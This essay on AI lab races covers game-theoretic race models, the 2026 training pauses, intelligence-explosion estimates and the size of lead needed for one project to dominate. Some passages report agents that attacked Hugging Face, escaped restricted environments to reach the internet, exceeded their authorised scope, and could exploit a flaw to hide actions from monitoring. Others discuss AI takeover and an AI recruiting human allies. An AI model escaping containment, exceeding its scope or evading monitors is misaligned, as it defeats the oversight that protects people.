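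In this model, a company that starts even one day late should give up immediately. If both companies kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying worthwhile even against a rival that never quit. The follower would still expect a loss at that point, so it would leave. Since it can foresee this, it has no reason to pay for research until then, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, likewise found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

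A follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. Fudenberg's team considered research in two stages, where a lucky follower can finish the first stage early and move ahead. They also modeled companies that see each other's progress only after a delay. In that model, a company can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than double the cost. A follower two steps behind quits, and the leader then advances one step per period. A follower one step behind may still try to catch up.

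Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 12. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always took the cheap step, the follower could rush, tie and expect half the prize, a net gain of 38. The leader therefore has to rush some of the time. The follower is indifferent between rushing and quitting when the leader's probability p of taking the cheap step satisfies

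p × 50 = 12, or p = 24 percent.

So the leader rushes 76 percent of the time, even though it is ahead and almost finished. This rises to 88 percent if the prize is worth 200. A company with a narrow lead is less able to slow down when the prize is more valuable.

Later models treated the pace of research as more uncertain. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) also found that both companies speed up when the follower catches up. According to *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a follower is more likely to choose a research path with an uncertain outcome, because an average result would leave it behind.

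People in experiments follow these predictions only loosely. *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and that wide gaps did not turn the race into a monopoly. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), a more recent experiment, found that effort was highest when the players were tied.

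Competition between AI laboratories fits the models of close races better than the one in which the follower quits. Anthropic earned billions of dollars while its models ranked second, so there is more than one prize. Followers often overtake, and the median model to top Epoch AI's index has stayed first for only about seven weeks. Laboratories use their models for weeks or months before outsiders see them, so no company knows exactly how far ahead it is. A follower might still quit if it believed that the last stage of the race had a single winner and that it could no longer overtake the leader.

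### Spending a lead on safety

A lead is still useful in a close race because the leader can use it to take precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

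Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B 0.6, and both know this. If each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, B would rather take almost any risk than lose. With no precautions, B scores 0.6. To stay ahead, A must limit its safety level to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70 percent.

The outcome is better if the teams are less hostile. Let e measure their enmity, so that the other team's success is worth 1 − e. If A chooses safety s, B can win by choosing s − 0.3, which is worth s − 0.3 to it. Letting A win is worth s × (1 − e). B therefore accepts defeat as long as

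s − 0.3 ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ 0.3 ÷ e.

With an enmity of 0.5, A can still win with a safety level of 0.6, and the probability of disaster falls to 40 percent. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, A can take every precaution and still win.

The next table gives the average probability of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The figures come from the paper's formulas.

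| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk in every column, mainly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

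Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is barely ahead cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation. If capabilities range up to 2 instead of 1, two fully hostile teams face no risk when they know nothing, a 33 percent risk when each knows only its own capability, and a 42 percent risk when each knows both.

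This advice is hard to apply to AI laboratories because the teams in the model choose once and never see what happens next, while real laboratories watch each other for years and can change course.

### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

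If the risk is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because each would earn more by racing even if a race followed. If the risk is above (1 − g) × α, constant racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between those limits both outcomes are possible, and both companies would prefer the safe one. This range is (1 − g) × β wide, so it exists only because each company's progress hurts the other. Faster safety research lowers both limits and makes a safe pace easier to sustain.

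One of their examples falls in the middle range. The leader slows to the speed of safety research until the follower catches up. If the follower then slows down too, the leader earns more than it would have by racing. If the follower keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race. The leader gives up its lead by slowing down in either case, so its decision depends on what it expects the follower to do next.

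Here information makes the world safer, the opposite of Armstrong's result. If companies can see each other's internal models, a company that breaks an understanding soon faces a rival that is racing too. If they can't, it can race in secret until it releases something. Suppose a company doing safety research advances at half of top speed, and one that races instead can hide its progress for 105 days, the time the public waited for a model of Anthropic's Mythos class. By the time its rival notices, the racing company has a lead worth about 52 days of work at top speed.

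A leader that slows down alone can make a disaster more likely. In one simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a cap on the leader's risk reduces the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if the follower is ignored. But when the follower keeps racing, the cap raises the total probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the unrestrained follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. A limit on how much goes into research reduces the total to 57 percent. These percentages depend on assumptions about risk that nobody can check, but the direction of the effect is plausible wherever the follower is less careful than the leader.

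The follower also has to be close enough to take advantage of a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading laboratories halted. That estimate may be reasonable for rivals outside an agreement to halt, such as Chinese companies. It is far too long for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were about seven weeks apart in September.

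In other recent models, more competitors also make matters worse. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common limit on research would stretch it to 69. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

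*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It models a leading country and a follower that can each race or stop, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Stopping alone would still put the leader at a serious disadvantage. With one plausible choice of the model's parameters, the leader's chance of winning would fall from 70 percent to 46 percent if it stopped while the follower raced. The leader might accept this if it valued coming second safely nearly as much as winning.

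Fear of losing may also affect people more than the danger does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development, but the data did not support the expected difference in behaviour between high and low risk. If laboratory managers behave similarly, a follower may cut its precautions just when the leader most needs it to slow down.

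### What the pauses of 2026 cost

The pauses of 2026 were much shorter than those in the models.

| Laboratory | What it stopped or withheld | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks for the environments |
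| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards add an average of 20 percent to the computation needed for some parts of training. If that applied to all of training, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would set OpenAI back by

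365 × log₁₀(1.2) ≈ 29 days.

The true figure is smaller because only some parts are affected. Even so, the permanent safeguards may have delayed OpenAI as much as the pause itself did. Experts told Fortune that the investigation probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, at most 0.03 percent of what OpenAI expects to spend on computing this year.

Despite its two-week pause, OpenAI retook first place on Epoch AI's index with Astra in September. Anthropic had little chance to use the pause to get ahead, because it was holding back some of its own training at around the same time.

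The September pause was shorter but went further, since it also stopped OpenAI's staff from using the company's best models. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI needed to know about these flaws, and it fixed them before resuming training on 1 October.

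Anthropic moved ahead on one ranking during those 11 days. Its Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index, where Astra had scored 53 earlier in the month. But OpenAI had paused only two days before the release, and Anthropic must have trained the model well before that. A rival would also have found it hard to plan around the pause, because OpenAI didn't announce that training had resumed until 23 October, three weeks after it restarted (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

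Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have caused a longer delay. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, never exceeded its scope on a test the company built after the Hugging Face attack, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time.

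OpenAI released the replacement on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI's model was 5.5 percent ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. In a ranking of 3D modelling it led by 47 Elo points, which means winning about 57 percent of comparisons.

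OpenAI's caution delayed it by a few weeks and perhaps lost it first place temporarily. Nobody can say how far ahead it would be without the delays. Google and the Chinese laboratories were too far behind in September for 11 days to make much difference to them. The experience is a poor guide to a six-month pause, which would give Anthropic enough time to train and release a successor.

### Promises to slow down

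Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This rule is close to the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The rule makes sense if a less careful company would otherwise take over. But Anthropic could seldom be sure that it had a significant lead, since its recent gaps with OpenAI are smaller than the error in measuring them. If both companies followed the rule, neither would have to stop in a close race, however dangerous their models were. Anthropic's pause in August shows that it will sometimes hold back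 part of its training anyway.

On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 people had also signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the tools needed for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

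Amodei also proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such evaluators help because they reveal internal progress before release, which gives laboratories less time to race in secret. They can also find faults that a company has missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

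At the end of September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for outside safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

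## Does a lead grow or shrink when AI speeds up AI research?

When AI speeds up research, the leading laboratory can get further ahead in discoveries while its lead in time shrinks. The outcome depends mainly on how many of the extra discoveries stay inside the laboratory.

### Two cars on a ramp

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, even if takeoff lasted for years. He said that leads of four months to three years are fairly common, and that a project might keep one while technology sped up around it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he withdrew part of this argument because he had found a mistake in it. Many readers had attacked the same step, but he said none of them had noticed the mistake.

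In his model, projects make progress by discovering ideas, and the more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. A project can share a discovery with everyone or hoard it, though others may later find a hoarded idea themselves. Kokotajlo had confused two measures of the leader's advantage. An idea lead is the number of useful ideas the leader has that the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the follower will take to have as many ideas as the leader has now.

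If two otherwise identical projects keep all their discoveries secret, the gap in capability between them grows as their research speeds up, but the second project still reaches each level of capability the same amount of time after the first. Kokotajlo then supposed that 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries. In that case, most of the acceleration comes from discoveries that help both projects equally.

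For example, two cars travelling at 10 metres a second, three seconds apart, are 30 metres apart. If each speeds up to 30 metres a second at the same point on the ramp, the distance grows to 90 metres and the gap stays at three seconds. If a wind pushes both up to that speed at the same moment, the distance stays at 30 metres and the gap shrinks to one second. If the wind provides 90 percent of the extra speed and each car's engine then adds the rest at the same point on the ramp, the cars end up 32 metres and 1.07 seconds apart.

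The same arithmetic applies to laboratories. If the number of ideas each can use doubles every year and the leader is six months ahead, the leader has 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as many ideas as the follower. The table shows what happens to the lead if research then speeds up until the number of ideas doubles every three months, assuming that the shared part of the speed-up comes first.

| Part of the speed-up that comes from shared discoveries | Leader's ideas compared with the follower's | Lead in time |
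|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 times | 1.5 months |
| 90 percent | 1.45 times | 1.6 months |
| Half | 1.7 times | 2.4 months |
| None | 4 times | 6 months |

If the laboratories share all new discoveries, the leader continues to have 1.4 times as many ideas as the follower, but a follower whose ideas double every three months reaches the level the leader has now in about six weeks. If each laboratory speeds up only through its own ideas, the follower stays six months behind the leader. The leader's ideas double twice in that time, so it has four times as many as the follower.

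The lead in time never rises above six months. Faster research cannot lengthen it as long as the follower has the same resources and goes through the same stages. For the lead to grow, something else has to hold the follower back or help the leader. Kokotajlo thought a leader might attract more talent and investment, collect more data from its users, or lobby for rules that hamper its competitors. But a project that keeps its ideas to itself gives up the money from selling them, and it can still lose them to spies, hackers and departing staff.

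A commenter suggested that leaks might not speed up along with research. If a secret still takes six months to leak, that delay covers half a doubling of ideas at the old pace and two doublings at the new one. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh shared progress. He also thought the leader could still come to dominate if it was doing about 30 percent of the important research when takeoff began. His 90 percent was only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share.

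### When the loop feeds itself

Research could speed up without any shared discoveries if AI improves the software that AI runs on. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software again. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an imaginary AI researcher to explain when this would happen.

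If an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, the same chips can run two researchers after two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

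Now let the second doubling take only three papers, and each later one 50 percent more than the one before. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, each three-quarters as long as the last. Together they add up to

2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months,

after which efficiency in the model is infinite. Real software would reach some limit first. The dividing line is whether a doubling takes more or less than twice as much research as the previous one.

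Forethought expresses this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last. With an r of 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer, but software that first doubled in one month would still improve about thirtyfold within a year. So even a feedback loop that slows down can leave a follower far behind for a while.

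Past progress suggests r is close to 1 and probably above it. Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. These figures measure how software improved as more people worked on it, and AI systems doing the research might do better or worse than people.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would follow full automation, starting with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able ones, all thinking 30 times as fast. They assumed software progress would at first be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Their median for r was 1.2, and they estimated about a 60 percent chance that progress would then accelerate further.

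Davidson and Houlden put the chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 percent. For the same progress within four months, the figures were 40 and 10 percent. These estimates assume that the number of chips stays constant. Since Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, three years of overall progress in their simulation requires six years' worth of software improvement. They say the results depend heavily on guesswork, especially about how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

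### What six months would be worth

Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so a developer with a six-month lead normally has √10, or about 3.2, times as much effective compute as its rival. The next table shows the multiple for the same lead after the acceleration.

| Progress that fits into one year | If all gains are shared | If all gains are private |
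|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months, 3.2 times the effective compute | 6 months, 3.2 times |
| 3 years | 2 months, 3.2 times | 6 months, 32 times |
| 10 years | 18 days, 3.2 times | 6 months, 100,000 times |

In the private case, the follower reaches full automation six months after the leader. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken one and a half or five years at the old rate. The table assumes a steady pace over the year. If progress accelerates, less of it happens in the first six months, so the leader's advantage is smaller at first and larger later.

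A follower with fewer chips does worse, and their equations make it possible to work out by how much. Software progress in the model is proportional to R^λ. R combines AI labour with computing for experiments, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. A follower with a fraction k of the leader's chips can run k times as many AI researchers and k times as many experiments with the same software. Its software therefore improves k^λ times as fast. If it takes the leader T months to get from one level to another, the lead grows by

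T × (1/k^λ − 1).

With λ at 0.5 and T at 12 months, a follower with half the chips loses another 5 months, so a six-month lead becomes 11 months. A follower with a tenth of the chips loses 26 months. With 70 percent of OpenAI's computing power, Anthropic would lose a little over 2 months. If λ is 1 instead, a follower with half the chips loses 12 months.

An advantage in chips can thus lengthen a lab's lead in time, but the feedback loop alone cannot do so when rivals have equal chips. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, describes a paper by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. They warn that a small lead could become decisive, because fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models.

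### Has the loop begun?

AI already does a good deal of AI research, but people disagree about whether the process can sustain itself. Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research in August, up from about 1 percent in March, with people supervising only the general direction. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. At that point, the company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. thezvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

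OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which regularly completes research tasks that would take its staff days. People still set the priorities. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites the critic Theo Jaffee, who uses OpenAI's own data to argue that AI cannot yet fully automate even smaller research tasks.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use rose from close to zero in February to around $150 in June and about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced in Willison (2026). The steepest rise began in late July, when Willison guesses staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had an unusually useful assistant for about a month before any customer did. But researchers could use four times as much AI without making four times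 as many discoveries.

The best outside evidence came on 5 November, when METR reported on its 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that the company's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though Infobae reports that METR considered this number very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old level.

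METR's overall estimate was a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Its index consists of tasks that are easy to check, at which AI has been improving especially fast, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express reports that users of the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. If a company's researchers were really 12 times as productive, its progress should have sped up by much more than a factor of two, unless something else, such as a shortage of computing for experiments, was limiting it.

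The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

Anthropic's pace doubled by its own measure, but in September the best public scores from any company on Epoch AI's index were still close to their earlier trend. Some of Anthropic's speed-up may therefore have come from catching up with companies ahead of it. The two trends are not directly comparable, because Anthropic uses its own version of the index and includes unreleased models. But if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace and left OpenAI's unchanged, Anthropic would have gained about six months of progress on OpenAI every six months, and the two companies were still close in November.

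### How strong the loop would have to be

Faster progress is not enough for an explosion. The loop also has to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition as three quantities whose product must be more than 1:

- the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1 percent increase in research effort, which they put at about 1, because both had roughly tripled each year
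- the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's index, which is unknown
- the number of points AI gains when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, which they put at about 6.5

The loop therefore sustains itself if one point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

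To estimate the actual figure, they noted that Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so on these numbers the loop was too weak. They also think it is getting stronger. A rise of 15 percent a point would double productivity in five points. If the newest internal model were less than five points above Mythos 5, and the staff polls were accurate, the condition would already hold. Outsiders don't have the model's score, and the polls are probably not accurate.

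The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of making a model. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to 7 percent, and the loop would be strong enough to meet it. Research effort has probably also grown faster than they assumed, which raises the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration a loose first draft and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

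Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be between 5 and 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the central estimate of Cunningham and colleagues is less than twice as strong. Naam expects each improvement in AI to speed up research by less than the one before, and further acceleration to need exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September. METR's report is evidence against this, but it does not refute his argument about diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of progress has become more expensive.

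A test by METR also supports the sceptics. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants' 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that a further 1 percent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work. METR then let six AI models try to improve on a highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they made only small contributions. However, METR published the test in July, before Astra came out. The record may also have had few easy gains left, because people had already improved it dozens of times.

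*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents that improve algorithms to robots that help pick apples and have so far picked the low ones. Progress would then come in spurts, each lasting until the agents had found the improvements within their reach. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expects these spurts to be large. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where within about three years AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems, and that persistence will turn up many more easy gains.

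Christiano now expects progress to become very fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi summarises the talks Christiano gave after METR's report as saying that AIs could take over within six to 12 months. But Christiano's original argument was about the size of the gap between one model and the next, so he can expect a very fast takeoff and still be right that a rival will have a slightly weaker model.

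### When the leader pulls away

A leader gains most when its discoveries are hard for others to repeat. Easy discoveries are a poor basis for a lead, because rivals' AI will soon make them too. A new source of training data or an unexpected method gives better protection. Anthropic redacted METR's report, which kept the causes of its speed-up from its rivals. But in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. For now, the most valuable ideas still come from people, who can take them to a rival if they change jobs.

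The leader must also keep its best models to itself, since a model on sale speeds up its rivals' research too. Let each new model double the pace of research for whoever can use it, and let the leader release each one after 105 days, as Anthropic did with its Mythos class. The follower has equal chips and no comparable model of its own. During those 105 days, the leader does 105 days more work than the follower, measured at the follower's pace. After the release both work twice as fast, so a lead that began at L days becomes

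(L + 105) ÷ 2.

A lead of 49 days grows to 77 with the first model, 91 with the second and 98 with the third. A lead of 183 days shrinks to 144, 125 and 115. Both leads approach 105 days, which is how long the leader withholds each model. A leader that never released its models could get further ahead, but it would have to pay for its chips without revenue from its models. The follower can also stay closer if it develops good models of its own, or if it uses the leader's models to build the next generation, as Parker Whitfill has suggested.

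A laboratory that keeps its discoveries secret gains little from them without enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly at large scales. In an extreme version, capability equals training computation multiplied by whichever is smaller, that computation or the quality of the algorithms. A laboratory with 10 units of each has a capability of 100. If its AI researchers raise the quality of its algorithms to 40, its capability stays at 100 until it gets more chips. A rival with worse algorithms, at 20, but 20 units of computation has a capability of 400. As long as leading laboratories buy chips at similar rates, a large part of their progress arrives at the same time, like Kokotajlo's wind. The leader pulls away only if it has enough chips to use its discoveries and its rivals do not.

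The last condition is fast retraining. In Davidson's model, an explosion took roughly three times as long when training runs initially took 100 days. With a six-month lead and three-month runs, the leader can train two more generations before the follower has the first. With a seven-week lead, like OpenAI's over Anthropic in September, the follower would start its own run before the leader had finished one.

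## How large a lead would let one project dominate the others?

The best-known estimate of the lead one project would need to dominate the others is about four months to three years. It comes from an analogy with the Industrial Revolution and assumes that technology will advance 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then. Even a lead that long would do little to help a project dominate unless the project could turn its better model into weapons, wealth or political control before anyone intervened.

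### Why Bostrom linked domination to takeoff speed

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) gives his definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A project with this advantage might be too cautious or too decent to use it. If the project did use it, it could become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

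Bostrom compared the length of takeoff with the gap between projects, which in past races was a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before the second project begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, the outcome depends a lot on whether progress accelerates. For example, if a project's capability first doubles in six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the number of doublings grows without limit as the project approaches one year. When the leader reaches the one-year mark, a follower three months behind has doubled its capability only twice.

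Bostrom also thought an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage. A commenter on Grace's summary gave as a reason that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world supremacy or destruction, while an AI might accept it.

A very capable model would not by itself let one project dominate the others. Grace points out that copies of one AI could do more work than all of humanity and still be used by thousands of competing customers, as most technologies are.

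### Thirty years in the industrial age

Kokotajlo (2019) rated countries' military strength in Elo points, the system used to rate chess players. He was fairly confident that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. A 400-point lead means winning about ten contests in eleven. His example is the Germany of 1939, moved back to 1910 with all its tanks and aircraft.

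This is convincing for battles, but conquest is harder. Few air forces could survive against aircraft 30 years newer, and Kokotajlo notes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. But Germany imported most of its oil in 1939, and if it had fought the world of 1910, that world could not have supplied everything its army needed. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, many of the Taliban's weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The Taliban lost power within about two months but retook it in 2021.

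Nobody has tested the 30-year claim between major powers, because none of them ever got that far ahead. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in November 1859, and Britain launched a better one 13 months later. HMS *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany had a ship of the same type in service within three years. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years but never tried to use it to take control of the world. One commenter on Grace's summary doubted that the attempt would have worked, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942.

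The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual example of a small force with better technology defeating an empire. Commenters objected that epidemics and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between human factions. If he is right, an AI might need a smaller technological lead than a country would, because its human allies would do much of the fighting.

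### Does the necessary lead shrink as progress speeds up?

Kokotajlo then divides the required lead by how much faster progress has become. If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial age, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times as fast. By the same rule, a six-month lead is decisive only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. For OpenAI's seven-week lead over Anthropic in September to be decisive, progress would have to be about 220 times as fast.

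In the scenario he sketched, the lead falls from a year to six months midway through takeoff. He wrote that those six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial age, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. The lead would therefore reach 30 years only in the faster half of his range.

The division also assumes that everything relevant to power speeds up equally. Suppose a new generation of weapons takes five years to design and five to build. If AI makes design ten times as fast but construction no faster, a generation takes 5.5 years instead of ten, and the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to 16.5 rather than 3. Kokotajlo assumed that the whole economy had accelerated, including factories, but in a software intelligence explosion, research could speed up enormously while construction hardly changed.

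He later called his model "a bit janky" in a comment below *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, after a reader asked whether domination should depend on a lead in ideas instead of time. He had guessed that the necessary lead was 0.3 to 3 years. He said that evidence that this lead shrank as the world produced more ideas would support a better model, but he had no such evidence.

Christiano accepts that the necessary lead shrinks. In *Takeoff speeds* he argued that a 12-month lead might be decisive in an accelerated world, but that getting so far ahead would be about as hard as building aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else. Kokotajlo had hoped to avoid this problem through secrecy, since a laboratory can guard its ideas better than a country can. Britain's textile methods, for example, spread even though it banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers.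 Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff at 30 percent or more, but he then noticed that shared progress shortens a lead measured in time, which brought him much closer to Christiano.

### Companies and states

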